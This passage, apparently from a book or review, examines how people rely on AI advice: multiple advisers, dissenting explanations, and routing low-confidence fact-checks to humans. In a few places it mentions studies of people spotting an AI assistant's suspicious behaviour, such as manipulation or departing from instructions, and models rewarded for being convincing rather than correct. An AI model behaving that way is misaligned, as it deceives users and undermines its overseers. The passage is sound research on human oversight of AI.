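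When two advisers disagree, the more accurate one is usually right. The high-agreement peers contradicted the AI on about 2.7 of the 15 reviews it got right and two of the five it got wrong, so the AI was right in 57 per cent of those disagreements. The low-agreement peers contradicted it at almost the same rate whether it was right or wrong, so it was right in 74 per cent of the disagreements, close to its overall accuracy of 75 per cent. Their objections gave people almost no information about whether the AI was right, yet reduced their reliance on it the most.

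### Advisers who make the same mistakes

It is generous to assume that the two advisers make mistakes independently. Suppose both are 60 per cent accurate, but the second repeats 120 of the AI's 160 mistakes instead of the 64 expected under independence. They now disagree on only 80 of the 400 questions, and those questions include 25 per cent of the AI's errors instead of 60 per cent. The AI is still wrong on half of the questions where they disagree. When they agree, they are wrong 37.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than the AI's overall error rate of 40 per cent, so a person learns almost nothing from their agreement.

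Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, measured how many mistakes two real models shared. Both models were trained on the same data to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The first was 88 per cent accurate and the second 89 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, the second would have corrected about 89 per cent of the first one's errors, but it corrected 40 per cent. A version of the second model with different training settings corrected only 28 per cent.

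A second model that disagrees with the first more often doesn't necessarily correct more of its errors. When Reingold and colleagues penalised the second model for agreeing with the first, the share of reviews on which they disagreed rose from 9 to 17 per cent. But the second model's accuracy fell to 81 per cent, and it corrected slightly fewer of the first one's errors. These figures imply that the first model was wrong in about half of the disagreements before the penalty and only about a quarter of those after it. Another method worked better. It gave extra weight in training to the reviews the first model had got wrong, which raised the share of corrected errors from 28 to 40 per cent, while accuracy fell from 86 to 83 per cent.

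Hard questions may make the problem worse if they have a tempting wrong answer. If two advisers both think Sydney is the capital of Australia, the second won't catch the first one's mistake.

### An argument against the AI

A second opinion that only contradicts the first gives people no basis for choosing between them, so Reingold and colleagues also tested second opinions that came with reasons. Their 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI. Some saw the AI's prediction with the supporting words highlighted. Others also saw another model's opposite prediction, with its supporting words highlighted too.

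People who saw the dissenting explanation accepted significantly fewer of the AI's wrong predictions and were not significantly less accurate overall. They also overrelied less than a group who saw evidence for both sides from a single model, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

But the researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Every prediction in the dissent group came with an objection, so participants couldn't use the presence of an objection to tell which predictions were wrong. The stable accuracy isn't evidence of better judgment either. The AI was right about 12 of the 20 reviews, or 60 per cent, and a later group of 45 people without AI averaged 61 per cent. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, following the AI less often has no predictable effect on accuracy.

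People who saw one explanation agreed with the AI much more than people who had never seen its predictions. People who saw the dissenting explanation agreed with it about as often as the unaided group did, differing significantly on only one of the 20 reviews. The dissent seems to have led people to rely on their own judgment again. This is harmless when they are as accurate as the AI, but harmful on hard questions where the AI is much more accurate.

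The AI was 87 per cent accurate on the full test set, but the 20 reviews used in the experiment were unusually hard for it. The experiment had no easier set of reviews for comparison. Other researchers have shown fact-checkers two opposing AI arguments, or shown people an AI's two most likely answers.

### Three advisers or five

More advisers might give people a better signal, since a vote of five to nothing is stronger evidence than a vote of three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet their partner again. They answered before and after seeing the AIs' predictions and reasons. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases.

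With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71 to 74 per cent on income and from about 64 to 68 per cent on dating, but didn't change significantly on reoffending. Accuracy with five AIs was not significantly higher than with one on any task. If the AIs' mistakes had been independent, following the majority would have been right 78 per cent of the time with three AIs and 84 per cent with five. The true figures were probably lower, because all the AIs had learned from the same 500 cases.

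Tsuchiya and Baba separated cases on which the AIs agreed from cases on which they didn't, which is the closest they came to sorting cases by difficulty. The table shows how often people who saw three AIs switched to the majority's answer when they had first disagreed with it.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
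| Income | Divided | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Divided | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Divided | 37% | 35% |

People followed unanimous panels much more than divided ones, which was sensible because unanimous panels were right more often. But whether a panel was unanimous or divided, people followed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Some of these averages come from very few cases per person, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little.

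When five AIs gave advice, people's answers improved on all three tasks after a four-to-one vote. After a three-to-two vote, the closest possible split, their answers didn't improve significantly on any task, and people became less confident on two.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute part of the influence of unanimous panels to pressure to conform. One participant said that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". But average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and no higher with several AIs than with one. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups, which could be chance. Some participants said they counted votes, a reasonable way to use several advisers that would produce much the same behaviour. In a further study with 88 people, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy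 nor reliance.

An extra adviser can also do harm by agreeing with a person who is wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates. When one AI confirmed a person's wrong answer and another gave the right one, people failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Such false reassurance would do the most harm on the 45 per cent of questions where the AIs beat people by more than 20 percentage points.

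### Two verdicts from one model

Agreement among advisers is easiest to misread when they aren't independent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The same language model assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Some participants saw only the verdict based on both, and others saw all three.

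The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the photo and specification verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the overall verdict was right.

| | Saw the overall verdict only | Saw all three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Photo and specification verdicts agreed** | | |
| Accepted right advice | 71% | 80% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 63% | 75% |
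| **Photo and specification verdicts conflicted** | | |
| Accepted right advice | 69% | 69% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 54% | 53% |

Seeing the opinions agree made people accept more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This was understandable, since agreement is usually a good sign and nobody had told them that it wasn't in this case. But a model that misjudges a car from its photographs may well make a related mistake about its specifications, so two opinions from one model deserve less weight than two from separate advisers.

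Seeing a conflict between the two partial verdicts on a car made no difference, whereas in the film-review experiments a contradiction made people rely on the AI much less. This may be because the overall verdict on a car always matched one of the partial verdicts. Participants who saw a conflict therefore saw two of the three verdicts agree in the AI's favour, rather than an outside opinion against it.

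The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the advice's reliability. That could help if the AI makes more mistakes when those verdicts conflict. In this experiment, however, the advice was just as reliable when they conflicted, and an accurate label would have had to tell people so.

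## Helping fact-checkers where the AI is least sure

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. Asked 50 times whether a sentence is true, it may answer yes 30 times and no 20 times. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used splits like this to find the sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about. They gave those sentences to people and tested which kinds of help from the same AI made people more accurate.

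The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to know how people can supervise AI as it becomes more capable. If the people who rate a model's answers during training mistake false ones for true ones, training rewards the model for being convincing.

### Fifty attempts at each sentence

The experiments used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The paper's example, from an answer about green lakes, is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

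The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted the most relevant passages, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

It did all this 50 times for every sentence. A program discarded the attempts that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The more common verdict among these became the AI's verdict, and its confidence was the share that agreed:

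$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{attempts giving the more common verdict}}{\text{all valid attempts}}$$

If 20 of 33 attempts return "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 0.61. Since every attempt returned one of two verdicts, the AI's confidence couldn't fall below 0.5. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Confidence-based routing, which the paper calls hybridization, uses a cut-off $T$:

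$$\text{final verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{the AI's} & \text{if confidence} > T \\ \text{people's} & \text{if confidence} \le T \end{cases}$$

This applies the rule of following whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the AI, but people don't have to judge their own accuracy. The system's designer sets the cut-off by comparing people's average accuracy with the AI's.

Jain and colleagues first had non-specialist online workers check all 1,918 sentences without the AI. The workers could search the web, and individually they were right 75.1 per cent of the time. Each sentence got about five ratings, and the majority rating was right 80.6 per cent of the time.

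| Sentences | AI right | Majority of people right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,638 with confidence above 0.62 | 92% | 82% |
| 280 with confidence of 0.62 or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The top row follows from the other two.) People did worse on the sentences the AI was unsure about, but the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points and theirs by only 11. Using people's verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3 per cent, which is complementarity, since it beats both the AI and the people alone. The gain is the share of sentences sent to people multiplied by their lead on those sentences:

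$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

That is about 30 more correct verdicts, and getting them took nearly 1,500 human ratings. The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure it. But a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular cut-off.

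### Nine kinds of help

The people checking the 280 sentences were still wrong more than a quarter of the time, so Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments with separate groups, one unaided and nine with help from the AI. Helping people with these sentences is difficult because the AI is less accurate on them than they are.

One group saw only the AI's search queries and results. Another saw the results and the quotations the AI had selected from them, with links to the web pages. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, which appeared in the form "low (65%)". The last group saw two full write-ups by the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Everyone who got help was also warned that it could be misleading.

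Quotations without reasoning or a verdict were the only kind of help that made people significantly more accurate than the unaided group.

| Help on the 280 sentences | Right overall | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

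(One caption in the paper puts the unaided figure at 69.3 per cent, but only 67.3 fits the other two columns. The "about 45%" is calculated from the rest of its row. These are averages for individuals, so they are lower than the majority vote in the previous table.)

Jain and colleagues count people as overrelying only where they do worse than they would unaided. By that definition, the group shown quotations didn't overrely. They did significantly better than the unaided group where the AI was right and slightly better where it was wrong, though the second difference could be chance. The group that also saw reasoning and verdicts did best where the AI was right but worse than a coin toss where it was wrong. Adding the confidence score to this display made little difference. People were right 84 per cent of the time where the AI was right, but they still did significantly worse than the unaided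 group where it was wrong.

The two kinds of help differ more clearly on the measure of discrimination used for other experiments, which is how much more often people's ratings match the AI's verdicts when it is right than when it is wrong. It can be calculated even for people who saw no verdict. The gap was about 33 percentage points for unaided people, 43 with quotations, and about 31 with the reasoning and verdicts added. The verdicts made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or not.

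Part of the reason may be how the researchers chose what to display. Of the AI's attempts that reached the majority verdict, they showed people the one that scored highest with a second model trained on human preferences. So when the AI was wrong, people probably saw one of its more appealing wrong arguments.

Showing a verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also did significant harm where the AI was wrong (p = 0.042). On these sentences the score could only range from 50 to 62 per cent, so it gave people almost no help in deciding which verdicts to doubt. These results don't show that the score itself caused the harm, though. A verdict alone did no significant harm, but the largest of the non-significant estimates was almost as large as the estimate for this display, so the displays may differ only in which side of the 0.05 threshold they fell on.

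People who saw the two opposed arguments were right 64.9 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the unaided group. This held both where the AI was right and where it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest display. They also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so this is a weak test of what debate between AIs could do.

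Search results alone made no significant difference either (68.7 per cent), although people spent longer on them than on any other kind of help. The unaided group could also search the web, which makes this less surprising. The AI helped only when it had picked out the relevant passages.

### Why quotations can help when the verdict is wrong

One of the paper's sample outputs checks a claim that strawberries provide a significant part of the recommended daily amount of vitamin C. The AI quotes one page saying that adults need 40 milligrams a day and another saying that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams. Even if the AI had then reached the wrong verdict, anyone who read the two quotations could still see that 100 grams of strawberries cover more than a day's needs.

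In that example the quotations are sound and the mistake comes afterwards. Jain and colleagues think this may often be the case, but point out that their analysis can't show it, because they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right and didn't record whether the quotations were. The quotations did have one advantage over the reasoning, which is that a program had checked that they came word for word from the search results. This meant the AI hadn't made them up, though the web pages themselves could be wrong.

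The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the headline result suggests. With nine kinds of help to compare, one could easily reach the usual significance threshold by chance, and the p-value of 0.023 for quotations would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. Quotations were significantly better than the opposed arguments and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other six kinds of help. There is much stronger evidence that showing reasoning and verdicts did harm where the AI was wrong (p < 0.001).

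Compared with showing quotations alone, showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy by about 7 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 where it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to a more accurate AI, they would be equally accurate with either display when the AI was right about 74 per cent of the time. Above about 76 per cent, accepting every AI verdict would be more accurate than using either display. Showing the reasoning and verdicts would therefore be the best choice only between about 74 and 76 per cent. Jain and colleagues found that varying the kind of help by level of confidence did no better than using one kind throughout.

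### Passages or explanations

An earlier experiment found much the same trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. ChatGPT's explanations included a verdict, which was correct for 78 per cent of the claims.

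| What people saw | Right where ChatGPT was right | Right where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 73 per cent of the time with passages and 74 per cent with explanations. They took two and a half minutes a claim with passages and one minute with explanations. Splitting the results by whether ChatGPT was right shows that people do better with its explanations if it is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Below that threshold, they do better with the passages. The threshold is close to the figure from Jain and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks and the AI systems were different. An AI that is right on 60 per cent of the sentences it is unsure about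 is well below both figures.

Giving people the passages and the explanation together did not significantly improve their accuracy over the passages alone, and seemed to reduce it where ChatGPT was wrong. They took 2.7 minutes a claim, so they evidently read the passages, but ChatGPT's verdict still influenced them.

Each group had only 16 people, so differences of a few points mean little, but the harm from wrong explanations was large. People who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation had usually noticed a contradiction. In one case, ChatGPT said a claim about where a judge died and was buried was false, but then gave details that confirmed it.

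Si and colleagues also found that, 81.5 per cent of the time, the passages contained everything needed to settle a claim. When something was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80 to 68 per cent, and people's accuracy also fell, whichever kind of help they had. Showing people quotations without a verdict therefore doesn't protect them from a failed search. This matters most for the sentences an AI is unsure about, because a failed search is one of the likelier reasons for its uncertainty.

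In a more recent experiment, people saw an AI's verdicts and still rejected most of the wrong ones. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess eight claims each. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents the AI had based them on. People used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, a discrimination of 38 points. Explaining the verdict, or the AI's uncertainty about it, made no significant difference to either figure.

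The documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64 per cent of people opened both for every claim, whereas most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked a link. Putting the evidence on the screen probably explains part of the good result. But people who doubted a verdict could also choose "do more research" instead of having to work out the right answer themselves, as the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiments did. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

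Explanations reduced how much people read. Among those who got no explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who got one.

### Practice and pay

The ten experiments produced too few ratings per sentence for majority votes, so Jain and colleagues collected more from people who saw the quotations. Sending the 280 sentences to these people raised the total to 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the sentences went to unaided people.

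The quotations can't account for all of those two points. Anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join, so this group had more practice than the unaided group it was compared with. Also, the quotations had given individuals a six-point improvement on 280 sentences, which adds only 0.9 of a point to the total for all 1,918 sentences.

In a later wave, the researchers opened both unaided and assisted experiments to everyone who had taken part before.

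| Whose verdicts replaced the AI's on the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Unaided people, first wave | 89.3% |
| Unaided people, later wave | 90.3% |
| People with quotations, later wave | 90.5% |
| People with quotations, reasoning and verdicts, later wave | 89.3% |
| People with all of these and confidence, later wave | 88.9% |

The quotations no longer made a significant difference. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 per cent, as high as the less practised group's accuracy with the quotations. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered overall accuracy to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004 compared with the unaided group).

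A beginner may not know what to search for or which sources to trust, and the AI's quotations supply both. Someone who has checked hundreds of sentences can do this without help, so the quotations are less useful to them. A bad verdict also does them more harm, because their own judgment is better and they lose more by deferring to the AI. That explanation fits the results, but practice may not be the whole cause. People chose whether to come back, and those who did may have been better at the task from the start.

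Money didn't reduce overreliance here, although it had in the maze experiments. The researchers repeated three of their conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for anyone who got at least 80 per cent right. Unaided people became more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, from about 61 to 67 per cent. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus.

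The bonus was probably a weak incentive, because a typical participant could not reach 80 per cent on these sentences, and someone who expects to miss the target gains nothing from extra effort. Extra effort may also help less here than in the mazes, because a fact-checker may only end up reading a persuasive wrong argument more closely. With the bonus, people who saw quotations were right 72.4 per cent of the time and unaided people 68.9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The quotations therefore produced a clear gain in only one of three comparisons with unaided people.

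### Telling people that the AI has passed

The calculation behind routing assumes that people judge a sentence the same way whether or not they know an AI was unsure about it. The unaided people in Jain and colleagues' experiments weren't told about an AI assistant. But a fact-checker given the sentences an AI can't decide would know why each one had been sent.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute breathing failure. For diagnoses that the AI usually got wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's mistaken predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy.

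But clinicians who saw this message left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did. Some seem to have taken the lack of an AI verdict as a "no", although they had all ticked a box to confirm that the AI might or might not have judged that the patient had the condition. A fact-checker might similarly take an AI's low confidence about a sentence as a hint that the sentence is false. That would be a guess, because the AI's confidence is low when its attempts are split, whichever verdict is slightly ahead.

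The effect isn't always harmful. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), people looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs that an AI had passed on to them. They were most accurate when they were told that the AI had passed on the photograph but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI classified half of them correctly. Its predictions were therefore no better than chance, and people lost nothing by not seeing them. People may have taken the message to mean that the photograph was difficult and deserved a closer look.

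### The mistakes that never reach a person

The AI fact-checker got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. Only about 111 of those were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The AI was confident about the other 125, so no person checked them. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5 per cent.

Sending more sentences to people doesn't solve this. On sentences where the AI was more confident, it was right 92 per cent of the time and the majority answer from people was right 82 per cent of the time, so people would have introduced more mistakes than they removed. Giving a random sample of these sentences to trained fact-checkers would at least show how many mistakes were getting through.

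Repeated attempts can reveal doubt only if the attempts differ. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers to which small open models had given a probability of at least 95 per cent, then asked the model each question ten more times. In 68 per cent of cases, the model kept repeating the same false answer. The DeepMind system should be less prone to this because it searched the web on every attempt, whereas these models answered from memory. But if every search finds the same misleading page, all 50 attempts may agree on a wrong answer.

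Other ways of measuring confidence have the same weakness. *HACK* (2025) studied wrong answers that models gave although they knew the right one, and found that the models were highly certain of between 9 and 43 per cent of them, depending on the model and how the researchers measured certainty. Newer and larger models also have this problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that models usually state less confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but that their confidence in wrong answers is often still high.

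The sentences an AI is unsure about are not necessarily the ones people find hardest to check. A majority of people misjudged about 290 of the 1,638 sentences where the AI was more confident, and about 80 of the other 280. Nearly four-fifths of these mistakes were on sentences that routing would not have sent to people. An AI may find an obscure fact on the first page it opens when a person would need half an hour, yet be unsure about a vague sentence that most readers would accept without difficulty.

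Jain and colleagues' experiments therefore show what helps people where the AI is least sure, which only partly answers what helps them where checking is hardest. The researchers already have about five unaided ratings for every sentence, so they could check whether the quotations still help on the sentences people most often got wrong. Whether people still outperform the AI on low-confidence items may depend on the task. This is one reason Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) went on to try routing on a much wider range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

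## The same test on nine kinds of task

Xu and colleagues, in a project that Jain led, collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some tested factual knowledge, graduate-level science, logic or understanding of a long story, and others came from an expert-level exam. In three of the sources, people read a record of an AI assistant's work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious.

The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer as its verdict and the average rating for that answer, after recalibration, as its confidence. The 420 participants were online workers who had experience evaluating AI but weren't experts in the subjects. They could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so "unaided" here means only that a participant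 didn't see GPT-5-mini's output.

The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the AI got 98 per cent of that source's questions right. They used 40 per cent of the remaining questions to choose cut-offs and the other 952 to test them.

### Four more right answers out of 952

On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority answer from people 49.9 per cent. Routing raised the AI's score to 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 1.6 points in the fact-checking experiments. The gain came from four more right answers, three of them to factual questions that people could look up.

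This table shows who was right on the 952 questions, with the AI's average confidence in brackets.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Majority of people right** | 390 (81%) | 85 (65%) |
| **Majority of people wrong** | 266 (77%) | 211 (52%) |

People could correct the AI on only 85 questions, or 8.9 per cent. A perfect router would have sent people exactly those questions and scored 77.8 per cent. But the AI was least confident on the 211 questions that people also got wrong, so a low cut-off mostly selects questions that neither could answer. The router sent people only nine of the 85. Since the net gain was four correct answers, it must also have replaced about five right AI answers with wrong human ones. Even the best cut-off, chosen with hindsight, would have added only 0.6 percentage points.

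Confidence was least useful on the questions about suspicious behaviour. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating or adjusting it, and all had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance. On 191 low-confidence questions from eight sources, the best AUC was 0.81, but some of that may come from differences between sources. Of the low-confidence questions in the test set, the AI got none of the 11 expert exam questions right and 14 of the 17 about suspicious behaviour.

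Questions about suspicious behaviour made up less than a fifth of the test set, but 28 of the 85 questions on which people could have corrected the AI. People tended to recognise kinds of manipulation they knew from everyday life, while the AI was better at detecting when an assistant had departed from its instructions. The factual questions that only people got right could be settled with a single search, while the AI did better on those that required chaining several facts together. The kind of question might therefore be a better basis than the AI's confidence for routing questions between people and the AI.

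The study was too small to measure a gain of 0.4 points. The researchers had planned it around the larger effect from the fact-checking experiments, and they estimate that it had a 5.4 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found. That is only slightly more than the 5 per cent chance that a test with the usual threshold will find an effect when none exists. The result is therefore compatible with no gain, although the 8.9 per cent ceiling doesn't depend on that test.

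### Showing people two likely answers

Xu and colleagues then looked for ways to help people with the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest. They took the bottom tenth from each source, or the bottom fifth for the reasoning puzzles, which gave 122 questions in the test set. The AI was right on 37.7 per cent of these. Without help, individuals were right 28.4 per cent of the time, and their majority answer was right 35.2 per cent of the time. People were therefore slightly behind the AI here, whereas in the fact-checking experiments they had been well ahead of it on its low-confidence items.

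A new group of 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's. The majority answer's accuracy rose much less, to 38.5 per cent, a gain of four right answers out of 122. Without the AI, voting had added almost seven points to individual accuracy, because people's separate mistakes partly cancelled out. Voting added almost nothing once people had seen the same two suggestions, probably because more of them made the same mistakes.

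| Individual accuracy | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Change (95% interval) | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, because the suggestions significantly helped people only where the AI was right. But perfectly appropriate reliance would produce the same pattern, since accuracy would rise where the AI was right and stay at its unaided level where it was wrong. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, at 12 points with an approximate interval of −2 to 26.

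Whether people overrelied on the AI depends on the definition. Jain and colleagues compared people with their unaided baseline, and by that definition we see no sign of overreliance here. On the questions the AI got wrong, individuals with AI help did slightly better than the unaided group. By majority vote they did slightly worse, getting 17 of the 76 right instead of 19, but a difference of two questions is too small to mean anything.

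People overrelied a great deal if every accepted wrong answer counts as overreliance. According to the paper's appendix, they adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. The 16-point gap suggests that they were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

The 61 per cent figure overstates overreliance, though. People who adopted a suggestion when the AI was classed as wrong still answered correctly 22 per cent of the time, so some of the suggestions must have been right. This can happen because the paper classes the AI as wrong when the most common of its 20 answers was wrong, but people saw two answers generated separately. On these figures, people accepted a wrong suggestion in about 48 per cent of the cases where the AI was classed as wrong. Often they would have been wrong anyway, since unaided people got four-fifths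 of these questions wrong.

The suggestions did mislead people on some questions, which the averages don't show. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, both suggestions were wrong, and the majority answered correctly without them but incorrectly after seeing them. Eight of the 15 were factual questions that people could look up. With only about three responses per question, some of these reversals are probably due to chance. The opposite mistake was at least as common, with the majority failing to choose a correct suggestion on 20 questions.

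### Splitting a question into parts

For another 59 people, GPT-5-mini split each of the same questions into about nine parts and proposed an answer to each part. The participants had to answer the parts on which its confidence was below 80 per cent, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its other answers. The AI then combined the answers into a final answer to each question.

This table gives the number of right answers by majority vote.

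| Kind of question | Total | Unaided | Two suggested answers | Split into parts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, needing a search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious behaviour | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| **All** | **122** | **43** | **47** | **36** | **46** |

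According to the paper's introduction, both kinds of help improved people's accuracy on these questions. But the appendix shows that splitting lowered individual accuracy from 28.4 to 26.3 per cent and also lowered the majority's score.

Splitting worked best on factual questions, which might require looking up one fact and then another. People answered nearly half of the parts, and the result beat both the AI and unaided people, though the lead over unaided people was only two questions. On the long stories, people answered almost none of the parts and the final score was the same as the AI's, so the improvement over unaided people came almost entirely from the AI.

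The science questions needed several pieces of specialist knowledge at once, and the assembled answers were nearly all wrong. Sometimes the AI was confident about every part, so people weren't required to answer any of them, and the final answer was still wrong. The fall from six right answers to one may be exaggerated, because the correct option was always listed first and participants chose the first option unusually often on these questions.

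The questions about suspicious behaviour scored zero for a different reason. The AI had split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people never got to judge that question. A conversation that touched on gardening, for example, became a list of questions about gardening. The AI had been right on 14 of the 17 when asked directly, so neither a lack of ability nor overreliance explains the score.

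The samples are small, and one strategy for splitting questions can't represent all such strategies. Still, the two kinds of help failed on different questions, so a designer would need to know what a question requires before choosing between them.

### A larger test with other models

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reported a second project that Jain led, with 3,957 questions, 416 lay participants and two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People and AI were more evenly matched because the researchers chose tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent. Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 62.5 per cent of the time.

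People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached 78 per cent accuracy. But actual routing averaged 0.3 points worse than the better of the two. That average covers 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and kind of help, and for each combination the researchers counted only the routing rule that did best on the test.

They also tried routing by the kind of question, using the patterns Xu and colleagues had noticed. A language model read each question and sent it either to an AI or to people. On average this did about a point worse than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It improved results on one set of questions about deception but made them significantly worse on a set about cultural knowledge. Rules drawn from one collection of questions don't seem to transfer reliably to another, though this kind of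 routing looked plausible after the first study.

Help from the AI did more harm than in the earlier study. Some people saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence in them, and others answered questions that Gemini had split into parts. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, the majority's accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent unaided to 20.6 per cent with the suggested answers. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 per cent to 21.8 per cent with splitting. On the questions the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with suggested answers and 11.5 points with splitting. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but these people were overrelying on the AI by either definition.

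Shi and colleagues did not establish that people were randomly assigned to the different kinds of help, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The AIs that helped people couldn't search the web, but the versions whose scores defined "right" and "wrong" could for two sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, the suggested answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, or about 79 questions. That drop probably explains no more than a third or so of the accuracy people lost on questions Sonnet got wrong.

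The contrast with the earlier study may come partly from how much people already knew. In the study by Xu and colleagues, when the AI made low-confidence mistakes, the majority answer among people working without AI was right only a quarter of the time, so bad advice could not lower accuracy much. The larger study also included mistakes the AI had made confidently, and the unaided majority answer was right on more than a third of the questions the AI got wrong. If overreliance is defined as doing worse with AI than without it, little of it can therefore appear on questions that hardly anyone can answer alone.

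### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

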